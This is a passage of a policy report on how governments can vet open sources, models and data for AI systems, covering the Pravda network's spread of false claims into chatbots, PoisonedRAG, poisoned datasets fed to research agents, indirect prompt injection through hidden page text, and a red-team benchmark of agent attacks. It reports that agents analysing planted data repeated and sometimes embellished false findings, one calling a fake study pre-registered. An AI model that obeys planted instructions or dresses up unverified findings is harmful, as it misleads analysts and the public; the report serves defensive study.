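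Almost anyone with a website can get a page indexed by a search engine, but getting it ranked highly is harder because search engines favour pages that match the query's wording and that other sites link to. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a disinformation research group, points out that linking to a page increases its reach even when the linking site refutes it. An agency that publishes a rebuttal should therefore name the false article without linking to it.

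Once a planted passage is in the prompt, the model may treat a false statement as fact or follow an instruction hidden in the text. A false statement needs no technical trick. In the test described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine's branding, and the chatbot's answer raised no doubts until the sixth paragraph.

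### The Pravda network

The best-documented case of mass-produced text turning up in AI answers is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material. (It is unrelated to the Russian news outlets of the same name.) The French agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted about 150 sites in the network, aimed at 49 countries.

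The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and channels on the messaging service Telegram, often in poor machine translation. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, estimated their output at 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the material was probably intended for software, and called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models.

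That conclusion is plausible but unproven. The network also lets Russian outlets evade European Union sanctions, which would be reason enough to run it. It was still doing so in early 2026, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

Wikipedia pages cite Pravda network sites in footnotes, which makes the sites look respectable. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint investigation by DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 pages in 44 languages, including 922 links on Russian pages, 580 on Ukrainian pages and 133 on English pages. Many supported biographies or chronologies of the war. The count does not show who added the links or how many supported a false statement, and some editors may have picked a local-looking site for a routine fact.

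NewsGuard then tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its analysts asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the false claim that President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which had never operated in Ukraine.

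### Why later tests found less

*LLMs grooming or data voids*, a peer-reviewed study from 2025, tested four chatbots with 13 questions, each asked four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually while casting doubt on them. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested four chatbots in five languages for ISD. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited sources tied to the Russian state, but there were only two links to Pravda.

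| Test | How the testers asked | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, published March 2025 | Neutral, leading and malicious questions on 15 false claims | 450 | 33.55% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids*, April 2025 | 5 of NewsGuard's questions, 5 very specific ones, 3 on widely refuted claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim; 8% referred to Pravda |
| Maristany de las Casas, published October 2025 | Neutral, biased and malicious questions on 5 topics | 300 | 18% cited Russian state-linked sources |
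| NPR with NewsGuard, July 2026 | Neutral and leading questions on 15 false claims | 180 | About three-quarters refuted the claim |

Part of the disagreement is about scoring. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caution, and a third of its questions were attempts to get misinformation. *LLMs grooming or data voids* also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest because it sells AI companies data for blocking false claims. The wording of the questions made a clear difference in the ISD test, where Russian state-linked sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to malicious ones.

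The larger disagreement is about why the models refer to Pravda. *LLMs grooming or data voids* attributes this to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. All 34 of the references to Pravda it found came in response to NewsGuard's questions or similarly narrow ones about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. The researchers argue that if Russia had successfully groomed the models, Pravda should also have turned up in answers on common topics.

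This is good evidence that chatbots have not been generally corrupted, but it does not rule out deliberate planting of false stories. A propagandist can look for a data void and fill it. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish F-16 instructor, Jepp Hansen, and reported that he had died in a missile strike. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) notes that the name had previously belonged to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so a search found little except the false story. The online journal Riddle Russia therefore argues that the two sets of findings are compatible.

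When Nordic fact-checkers asked Microsoft's Copilot in Danish whether a Dane had died in the attack, it said yes and cited only the Danish Pravda site. The fact-checkers' report, Källkritikbyrån's *Så infiltrerar ryska propagandasidor AI-chattbottar i Norden* (2025), says that chatbots recognised most of the twelve Russian narratives tested and did worst on recent or little-known ones. None of these tests could reliably separate what a model learned in training from what it found by searching.

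The lower figures are probably the better guide for an ordinary user. An intelligence analyst is in a worse position because the job is largely asking about small places, unfamiliar names and events that happened an hour ago.

Live search has also changed how chatbots fail. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* summarises an August 2025 NewsGuard audit, which covered false claims in the news generally. Over the previous year, as chatbots gained access to the live web, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and the share of false answers rose from 18% to 35%. By January 2026 the share of false answers had fallen to a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

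Results for a public chatbot may not apply to a government's version of it. Blachez (2026) found in *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* that Le Chat repeated half of a set of state-sponsored claims about the war in Iran when asked in English. The French armed forces ministry uses Mistral's technology, but says its tool is customised and completely different. Only a test of the ministry's own tool could show whether it repeats such claims.

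### Poisoned research data

An attacker who knows both the question and the database can be much more effective than Pravda. PoisonedRAG, an experiment that Wei Zou and colleagues published in 2024, planted documents with two parts. One part resembled the target question so that the search would rank the document highly. In the simplest version, this part was a copy of the question. The other part argued for the attacker's answer. With five such documents per question in a database of millions, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

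Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested a harder and more realistic case, in which the attacker doesn't know the exact question or where the system will look. They planted datasets rather than scientific papers. The attacker downloads a public dataset, alters it, and uploads the altered copy with a misleading description. A scientist's AI agent finds and analyses the copy, and the honest scientist may then publish the result as an independent finding.

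The team did this for five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. For example, real data on police traffic stops in Philadelphia ended in mid-2018, so they added fake records up to the end of 2024. They made two versions of each dataset, pushing towards opposite conclusions. One researcher poisoned the data, and another separately wrote the research requests, none of which mentioned a dataset. The team then ran three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) on three versions of each request, five times each, for 450 runs.

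The agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84.22% of runs, and in 49.56% of runs the final report contained the false findings without any caveat. Agents that downloaded the data were therefore fully deceived about 59% of the time. The poisoning worked equally well in both directions. Gemini did worst at 62.0% and Codex best at 31.3%.

Agents flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and usually attributed it to honest error. Some made the fraud more convincing. One claimed that the poisoned study was pre-registered, meaning that its researchers had published their plan in advance, and others repeated criticisms of the genuine dataset from the fake one's description. Asking agents for a critical analysis cut the share of false conclusions from 61% to 27%, partly because they downloaded the dataset less often, but did not make them better at recognising the tampering.

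A structured audit worked far better. The team told the agents to look for papers that cited each dataset, check its download counts and similar signs of use, run simple statistics, compare it with related datasets, and consider whether someone had manipulated it. In 150 runs with the audit, no report repeated the false findings without a caveat, and the agents flagged the poisoned data 77.33% of the time. Comparison with related datasets was the most informative check. In three cases, agents using the audit wrongly advised against a genuine dataset.

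An agency should copy the audit but not expect a perfect score. Nobody designed the poisoned datasets to pass it, whereas a real attacker could inflate the download count and upload several fakes that agree with one another. The researchers also built the agents' search tool and told them to use it first, which may have affected how often the agents found the poisoned datasets. The experiment ended with the agent's report, so it does not show how many false findings would get past a scientist or a journal.

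### Instructions hidden in a page

Hidden instructions like those in CAISI's hijacking tests work because a language model receives its legitimate instructions and the retrieved passages as one continuous text. An attacker might use white text on a white page to tell any AI reading it to leave out a certain company or forward the user's files. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a consequence of connecting models to outside data and tools, and argues that defences built for models that only answer questions cannot be applied unchanged to models that act.

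An agency can mark retrieved passages as quotations and tell the model to ignore any instructions in them. This helps, but the warning is only another instruction, and a cleverly written passage may override it.

Splitting the work between two models gives stronger protection. A reading model, with no tools or passwords, opens the page and fills in a fixed form stating who claims what, where and when. Ordinary software rejects any entry in the wrong format. A second model, which can use tools, sees only the completed form. An attacker can still get a false claim onto the form, but a field that accepts only a date cannot hold an instruction to forward files. Free-text fields need tight length limits, and the second model should need a person's approval for anything it cannot undo.

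### Checks for live sources

No single check covers all the ways in, so an agency needs several.

| Check | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list of exact web domains | New propaganda sites and imitations of known outlets | A false story that a listed outlet repeats |
| Separate grades for source and claim | Weak claims that borrow a good outlet's reputation | A reliable source's honest mistake |
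| Count of independent origins | Copies and translations | Planted stories with seemingly unrelated origins |
| Age and edit history | New domains and fresh vandalism | Old domains under new owners; patient editors |
| Reading model without tools | Most hidden instructions | False statements |
| Human check of the original | Claims that the cited page does not support | Errors that the checker's other sources share |

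An approved list works better than a list of banned sites because banned publishers move to new addresses. The Nordic fact-checkers found that ChatGPT refused to link to Pravda's old addresses but linked to its newer ones. Sadeghi reports that in May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but repeated the same stories from other propaganda sites. The software should match exact domains, since a model that looks for the name "Le Point" may accept an imitation. When no approved source covers a question, the assistant should report that it found nothing, so some questions will again go unanswered, as they did before chatbots had live search.

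An agency can grade sources with the two-part system used in NATO intelligence work. A letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to F (reliability cannot yet be judged), and a number rates the claim from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 6 (truth cannot be judged). A likely story from an unknown blog might get F2. Staff should assign the letters, because a model may invent credentials, as the research agents did. They may also need to give the same source different letters for different subjects, since a state news agency can be an excellent source for what its government announced but a poor one for what happened at the front.

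Checking a website's age means looking up when its domain was registered and when the site began covering the subject. On Wikipedia, the assistant should read a version that has stood for at least a day, to guard against timed edits as a day's delay would for training snapshots. The analyst should also open the footnote and see who added it, because a sentence that relies on a Pravda link should get the same grade as Pravda.

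If a claim could lead to an accusation, a payment, a public warning or the use of force, a person should check it against the original page rather than rely on the assistant's summary. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. The system should save a dated copy of each page, since the page may later change.

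*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) warns that analysts and AI systems now rely on many of the same public sources, so both may reason from the same corrupted material. An analyst who checks an AI system's answer against Wikipedia may only be rereading the system's source. Analysts should check the most serious claims against a different kind of source, such as a satellite image or a phone call to someone at the location.

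### Twelve articles, two origins

Suppose an analyst asks an AI assistant whether a missile has destroyed a fuel depot in a foreign port. The assistant answers yes and lists twelve articles. The analyst sorts them by publication time, follows their links, and looks for shared photographs and mistakes. Six of them misspell the harbour's name in the same way, which suggests they may share a source.

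| Articles | Where each got the story | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Six news sites in six languages | Machine translations of a Telegram post | Telegram post |
| Two state news outlets | Quotations from the post | Telegram post |
| One foreign blog | A link to one of the state outlets | Telegram post |
| One Wikipedia article | A footnote to one of the six news sites | Telegram post |
| One local newspaper | Its reporter's interview with the harbour master | Local reporter |
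| One national newspaper | Credit to the local newspaper | Local reporter |

The twelve articles come from two sources, which agree on less than the assistant suggested. The local newspaper reports that a fire closed one berth overnight and does not mention a missile. The anonymous Telegram post says that a missile destroyed the depot.

A short calculation shows why the count matters. Suppose an independent report is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. With k independent origins:

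$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times 3^{k}$$

If the analyst first gave the claim a 10% chance, the odds were 1 to 9. Twelve independent reports would raise the probability to 99.998%, two would raise it to 50%, and one to 25%. The fire reports trace back to two original sources and the missile reports to one, so treating the articles as independent would have made a weak rumour look almost certain. Even 25% is too high for the missile claim if the Telegram channel would have published it whether or not it was true. In that case the multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 10%.

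The analyst might therefore report that a fire closed a berth (B2) and that one anonymous channel blames a missile (F6). The analyst would then look for a third origin, such as a satellite image of the depot.

This method can fail against a careful opponent. Sadeghi describes how the Russian operation Storm-1516 set up fake American local newspapers, including a "Boston Times", to make its stories look like local reporting. Even if an article appears on a different website or in a different language, it counts as a separate origin only if the analyst can identify a person or organisation with its own access to the event.

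### What a strict list costs

If the agency had approved only large international outlets, the assistant would have missed the Telegram post and the local newspaper, which had the best account of the fire. Much of the value of open-source intelligence comes from early and local reports, often from people no official list would include. Because Russia does not actively report its combat deaths, DFRLab has used obituaries and other posts on local Telegram channels to count them. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only refutation was in Turkish.

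Strict source lists are most limiting in smaller languages. Sadeghi points to tests in which chatbots were especially prone to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, because reliable material was scarcer. A strict list protects users in those languages but may leave the assistant with almost no sources.

A second list, for leads, recovers some of the information that a strict list excludes. The assistant may search these sources and show an analyst what they contain, but it may not use them to support a statement in a finished report until someone has traced where the information came from. Software should attach the "lead" label to each passage and carry it through every summary, because a model can easily drop the label when it condenses ten pages into a paragraph.

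If tracing a claim takes 20 minutes and the assistant produces 60 claims a day, tracing them all would take 20 hours of staff time a day. The agency therefore has to trace only the claims that matter, and sometimes act before it has finished. A flood-warning office that sees a single unconfirmed post about a failing dam should call the dam's operator at once, because the call takes little effort. An office drafting sanctions against a named person can wait until it has traced the claim to a second origin.

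## Deciding whether an open source is acceptable for a given use

Whether an open source is acceptable depends on what it will be used for. A volunteer-run website may be reliable enough to tell a caller when a museum opens, but far from reliable enough to justify stopping someone's benefits. With a written decision rule, officials ask the same questions about every source, and a colleague can check their answers later.

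### A rule with four questions

For each source, an official gives a score from 0 to 3 on four questions.

| Score | How bad is a wrong output? | Who can write to the source? | How much does public knowledge help an attacker? | What is the realistic substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It harms nobody | Only the agency | Not at all | Nothing else would work |
| 1 | Someone loses time | Named people whose changes the agency can check | A little | No safer, or far more expensive |
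| 2 | Someone loses money or a right, and the agency can put it right | Many contributors, or strangers who influence a named publisher | It makes attacks noticeably more likely to work | Safer, but somewhat worse or dearer |
| 3 | Someone dies or suffers lasting harm | Almost anyone | It lets outsiders practise on a system they cannot reach | Safer, as good and available now |

The harm score should cover all the damage the component could do, including damage unrelated to its answers. For example, the malicious LiteLLM releases stole passwords, so the same package should score higher on a machine that holds citizens' records than on an isolated one.

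The first three scores combine into a risk score:

$$R=H\times\max(W,K)$$

H is the harm, W is the score for write access and K is the score for public knowledge. The formula takes the higher of W and K because an attacker needs only one way in. It multiplies by H because an easy attack matters little if a wrong output hurts nobody. The verdict depends on the risk score and the substitute:

- With a risk of 0 to 2, use the source after the ordinary admission checks.
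- With a risk of 3 or 4, add a control against the weakness that raised the score. If the substitute scores 3, use that instead.
- With a risk of 6 or 9, refuse the source if the substitute scores 2 or 3. Otherwise, use it only if a safeguard outside the AI system would stop a wrong output from doing harm, and a named official accepts the risk in writing.

The scores are rough ranks, so a source with a risk of 6 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one with a risk of 3. The cut-offs are also a matter of judgement. Two people should score each source separately and discuss any difference. The rule covers only deliberate attacks, so a source can pass and still be inaccurate or unfair. The agency has to test for those problems separately.

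### Three uses

Suppose one agency runs a chatbot that answers public enquiries and cannot access anyone's account. Another uses a model to read benefit claims and flag some for an official to examine. A defence ministry uses a system that identifies vehicles from radar data for a weapons crew.

| Use | Source | H | W | K | Risk | Substitute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Open-weight model | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1: commercial model | Use |
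| Chatbot | Public set of questions and answers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2: the agency's enquiry records | Use |
| Chatbot | Live web | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3: the government's own pages | Refuse |
| Chatbot | Software packages | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Use |
| Benefit claims | Open-weight model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1: commercial model | Use with a control |
| Benefit claims | Public dataset of claims | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3: the agency's past claims | Refuse |
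| Benefit claims | Live web and social media | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3: official registers | Refuse |
| Benefit claims | Software packages | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Use with a control |
| Target recognition | Public pretrained weights | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1: private pretraining | Only with an outside safeguard |
| Target recognition | Public radar images (MSTAR) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 2: unpublished images | Refuse |
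| Target recognition | News and social media | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3: the ministry's own sensors | Refuse |
| Target recognition | Software packages and simulators | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | Only with an outside safeguard |

Most open material is good enough for the chatbot. Outsiders can query it as often as they like, so hiding its base model would gain the agency little. The exception is the live web, because anyone can plant a page there and the government's own pages answer the same questions better. If the chatbot could change a citizen's bank details, the harm score would rise to 2 and the open-weight model would need a control, such as a separate identity check.

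Benefit claims contain medical and financial details, so an agency has good reason to run an open-weight model on its own machines. But a dishonest applicant could download the same model and practise hiding instructions to it in a supporting letter. The agency can control this risk by letting the model only fill in a fixed form and leaving the decision to an official. If the system stopped payments by itself, a family might lose its home before anyone corrected the mistake. The harm score would then be 3, and the model's risk would rise to 6.

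The agency's past claims are a better training set than a public one, but an attacker could still have influenced them, because applicants wrote them. If earlier frauds went unnoticed, the records list them as honest claims, and a model may learn to approve the same kind of fraud. Investigators should re-examine a sample of the claims before the agency trains a model on them.

MSTAR is acceptable on tampering risk, because a known body made it and an agency can compare copies, but it fails on public knowledge, because an adversary can train a surrogate model on the same images. The ministry can still use it for research and to test whether its own methods work at all. No affordable substitute for the pretrained weights and the packages is safer, so the ministry needs a safeguard outside the AI system, such as a second type of sensor. Requiring a person to confirm each target is a safeguard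 only if that person has enough time and independent information to disagree.

### Testing the case for openness

Several of these decisions depend on whether a closed product would be safer. In 2024, the American cybersecurity agency CISA argued for openness in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*. It distinguished harms that the person running a model intends, such as a cyberattack, from harms that person wants to avoid, such as a hidden flaw in a power company's system.

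An agency choosing components mainly faces harms it wants to avoid, but much of the public argument is about harms that users cause on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, warns that users can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards. That may be a good reason to regulate the release of such models, but a benefits office's decision to use a published model doesn't affect whether criminals can get it.

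CISA argues that developers can give others confidence that a model contains no backdoor by training it on public data or in a way that outsiders can verify. Few developers do this. CISA acknowledged that users of models with open weights but no open data have only a limited ability to find or fix flaws. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), CISA's July 2026 guide advises federal agencies to treat an "open source" model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance if they cannot see enough of its training data and process.

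Outsiders can inspect open software and sometimes do. Kobie (2026), in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*, reports that the security firm ControlPlane used AI models to scan 349 codebases from 33 British public bodies and found problems in two-thirds of them. At the Planning Inspectorate, a working login credential had been in public view for 18 months before outsiders found it, and an attacker could have found it first.

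The two-thirds figure is not evidence that publishing code makes it worse, because the scan did not include a matching set of closed code. In December 2026 the British government announced that an AI trial had found more than 1,300 flaws in systems across 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026). Faults seem to be common in government software generally.

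Users of open software can also repair it themselves. *Increased security through open source* (2008) points out that only the producer of a closed program can release a fix. In practice, most agencies wait for the maintainers of open software to fix it. Ingham (2026), in *Minister says 32 government services offline over PHP security flaw*, reports that 32 British government services were offline in October 2026 because of a flaw in PHP, the open-source language behind many websites. Years of public inspection had not removed the flaw. The official advice was to update PHP or take a site down until it had the fix.

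The argument about dependence on vendors is strong. Ordinary open-source software often has no realistic substitute. CISA cites research that put the cost of producing the world's open-source software at $4.15 billion and its value at $8.8 trillion. Open models do have commercial substitutes, which tend to be more capable, but the gap has narrowed. R Street's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2025 study by Haiman Wong for an American think tank, cites an estimate from late 2024 that the best open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the lag at less than a year. An agency may lose little by using an open model for a routine task.

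Running a model on government machines helps protect the agency's own data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this among the benefits of open weights, along with work in places without a reliable internet connection and easier adaptation to less common languages. In January 2025, chat histories and software keys leaked from a database that DeepSeek had left exposed. R Street counts this leak as a concern about open-source AI, but an agency running the downloaded model on its own machines would not have sent its chats to that database.

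### Testing the case for restriction

Critics object that nobody is answerable for open components, an objection the law firm Crowell & Moring gives in *Artificial Intelligence and Open Source Data and Software* (2025). Contributors may be unknown, maintainers may offer no support, and datasets often lack a clear record of where they came from. Having a commercial supplier helps most with support and compensation, because the agency has a company it can contact or sue. It doesn't prevent wrong outputs, and an agency can often buy a support contract for open software too.

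Closed products also contain much of the same material. R Street notes that OpenAI trained GPT-3, a closed model, partly on Common Crawl, so strangers could write to part of its training data. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that passes text through a hidden procedure, which may include several models and extra steps before and after them. A buyer sees even less of a closed model than of an open one, because they can test its answers but cannot scan its parameters. This is why the commercial model scores only 1 as a substitute in the first two uses.

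Private data has weaknesses too. It is often limited in quantity, as with AFIR's few thousand support tickets, and a change in benefit rules can make years of past claims misleading. It can also leak. The Planning Inspectorate, for example, published code containing a credential that gave access to all of its document collections on Microsoft's SharePoint service.

The remaining objection is that adversaries can also read public sources. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) illustrates this danger with security fixes. Developers who put a fix in a public repository before releasing it to users give attackers extra time to work out the flaw. The paper recommends keeping such fixes private until release, which restricts very little and only briefly.

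NHS England tried a much broader restriction. In May 2026 it ordered several hundred code repositories closed to the public, after reports of flaws found with a powerful Anthropic model. According to OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026), independent researchers had already archived the code. Closing the repositories therefore did little to keep it from a determined attacker. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reported in November that the withdrawal was continuing. Both publishers campaign for or support open source, but their views don't affect whether the archives exist.

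Britain's Government Digital Service responded within days with *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It accepts that published code can modestly help an attacker and that AI may increase that help, but it considers unfixed flaws the larger danger. Departments should keep code open by default. To make an exception, they should write a short threat model that names the attacker, how publication would help them and the realistic path to harm. They should also set a time limit on the exception and review it.

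That advice is sensible for code but applies only partly to models and training data. Once engineers fix a flaw in a program, knowing about it is of little use against updated systems. They cannot fix a recogniser's weaknesses one at a time in the same way, as the repeated attacks on KataGo showed. The threat model is still the right test, and under it a military radar dataset would qualify as an exception far more easily than the code for a government website.

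### Comparisons of open and closed components

No study settles whether open or closed components are more secure. *A Quantitative Study of Security Bug Fixes of GitHub Repositories* (2020) cites Ransbotham's finding that attackers targeted open-source software more often than closed software. This gives some support to the case for restriction, but more attacks do not necessarily mean more damage. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) cites Anderson's argument that security should not depend on whether developers work in the open. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found that flaws in open packages were lasting longer despite more community involvement. However, some fixes in its data were dated before the flaw was disclosed, so it could not accurately measure how quickly maintainers responded.

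*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful comparison of language models. The team had 947 people play a game of attacking AI agents, for example by planting instructions in a document, which produced 194,331 different attacks. They then ran 210 of the best attacks on 34 language models and scored each result from 0 (the attack failed) to 1 (it fully achieved its aim).

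Closed models generally resisted better, even though the players had practised mostly on them, which if anything should have put them at a disadvantage. But the closed models probably had their providers' extra filters, while the open-weight models ran without any. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, averaged 0.34, better than OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. Larger models were not noticeably safer than smaller ones, but switching on reasoning usually helped.

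An agency that buys a closed model also gets its filters, so the comparison is fair if the agency would otherwise run an open model without any. It does not show what would happen if the agency added its own filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes defences for open-weight models as less well studied, so an agency should not assume that its filters would close the gap.

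CISA's 2026 guide describes open-source software as "no more or less risky than other software", as quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*. That is a reasonable starting assumption for software because engineers can read and repair open code. The case for openness is weaker for a model with open weights and undisclosed training data. It is weakest for the training images of a system that an enemy wants to fool, because the enemy can use them to practice fooling it and outside inspectors can do little to fix the vulnerability.

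### Mixed approaches

Many agencies can fine-tune a public base model on private data, and for a small model like AFIR's, the extra cost is low. In the decision rule, this can lower the score for public knowledge, because it hinders attacks prepared on the base model. It does not lower the score for write access, because a backdoor may survive the fine-tuning.

Secret test sets are worth having whatever model an agency chooses. Bazinska and colleagues published most of their attacks but withheld the strongest. The published attacks averaged 0.18 across the models, while the 210 attacks in the benchmark averaged 0.56. Much of the difference arises because the researchers deliberately chose the strongest attacks for the benchmark, but an agency that tested only with the published ones would still greatly underestimate its model's vulnerability.

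Good secret tests take many people to write, and they lose value with use. Sending them to a commercial model reveals them to the provider. An agency that tests an open-weight model on its own machines can keep them secret.

Using several sources makes poisoning harder only if they share no upstream data. Two vendors may both have trained their models on Common Crawl, so agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems. Training separate models on separate datasets gives a better comparison. For a system like AFIR's, each extra model would take about an hour to train, but most agencies could not train a second large model from scratch.

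A government-curated collection gives the agency control over who can write to it. The main drawback is the staff time it takes. If three people can read 7,000 short examples in a week, 100,000 examples would take about 43 weeks of one person's work, before any corrections. Several agencies could share the work, but an attacker who stole or poisoned the collection would affect all of their systems. If the government publishes the collection, adversaries can read it as easily as they can read MSTAR. A ministry could publish older images for researchers and keep recent ones for training and testing.

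R Street examines three other compromises, two of which restrict access. Under controlled access, users apply for a model and accept conditions, as with Meta's Llama. Under tiered access, everyone gets a basic version and some users get more, usually by paying. Both methods aim mainly to prevent misuse of a model and do less for an agency worried about poisoned training data. R Street acknowledges that attackers can also get through an application process or pay for access.

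Federated learning, which is more relevant to governments, lets several organisations train one model together. Each trains on its own machines and sends only its changes to the model's parameters to a central computer, which combines them. Ten allied defence ministries could train a radar recogniser this way without sharing their images. But every partner could then alter the shared model, and R Street warns that a malicious participant can send corrupted changes. If the central computer takes a simple average, it divides each partner's change by ten, but a partner could offset this by making its change ten times as large. A cap on the size of each change limits this, though a partner could still send small harmful changes over many rounds.

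## Writing the policy and putting it into contracts

A decision rule for open sources is useful only if officials have to follow it. A written policy can make the rule binding inside an agency, and contracts can extend parts of the policy to suppliers. Several governments already have laws, purchasing rules or guidance on AI security that such a policy must fit, though few of these documents deal directly with choosing open sources.

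### What American rules require

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems that the department acquires. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), from AGORA's public collection of AI laws, lists data poisoning among the supply-chain risks that the framework must cover. The framework also covers training data, model parameters and source code. Contractors have no duties under the section until the Pentagon writes the framework into its purchasing rules, and Congress set no deadline for that.

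Congress wanted the framework to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which covers contractors' computer security. The Pentagon has since suspended the second phase, due in November 2026, while a task force reviews the scheme, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). Contractors still have to assess themselves.

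Section 1512 sets firmer dates, giving the Pentagon until mid-June 2026 to adopt an AI security policy covering threats such as altered models, malicious model files and supply-chain attacks, and until 31 August to report to Congress on its current practice. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) does not require the Pentagon to publish either document, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it met the deadlines.

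Section 1532 bans AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, or by the investment firm High Flyer and its affiliates, from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. The Secretary only has to consider issuing guidance against other companies from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes the ban as covering all AI from those countries. Officials should read the sections themselves rather than rely on summaries, since even the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists data poisoning under section 1512 instead of 1513.

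A Department of Homeland Security order dated 24 July 2026 similarly requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they have, though they can request exceptions. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology. To comply, an agency has to know what technology its suppliers used to build their products.

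A July 2025 executive order and a later White House budget-office memo require the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon gave its buyers template contract language for these rules in October 2026. The rules concern what a model answers rather than who might have tampered with it. But they require buyers to ask suppliers for documents about the model, and an agency could ask about its origins at the same time.

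The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the American government, has an AI clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies to purchases of language-model products that handle government data. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must report within seven days any change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful, and the government can test the model and suspend its use at any time. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that contractors have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.

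The Pentagon's new rules for software development took effect on 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and treat AI-written code as unverified. This record resembles a bill of materials for AI, but it covers the AI that helps to write software, not the training data of every AI system the department buys.

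NIST's general catalogue of security controls already applies to federal civilian systems. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays that adapt the catalogue to AI, including fine-tuned models and agents. An overlay is guidance unless an agency's own policy or a higher-level rule requires it.

A Senate bill from October 2026 would go further than any of these for the largest suppliers. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report security incidents within 72 hours and material vulnerabilities within seven days, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill is not law, and it would not help with a model that an agency downloads for free, because its maker has no contract.

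### Britain, the European Union and Australia

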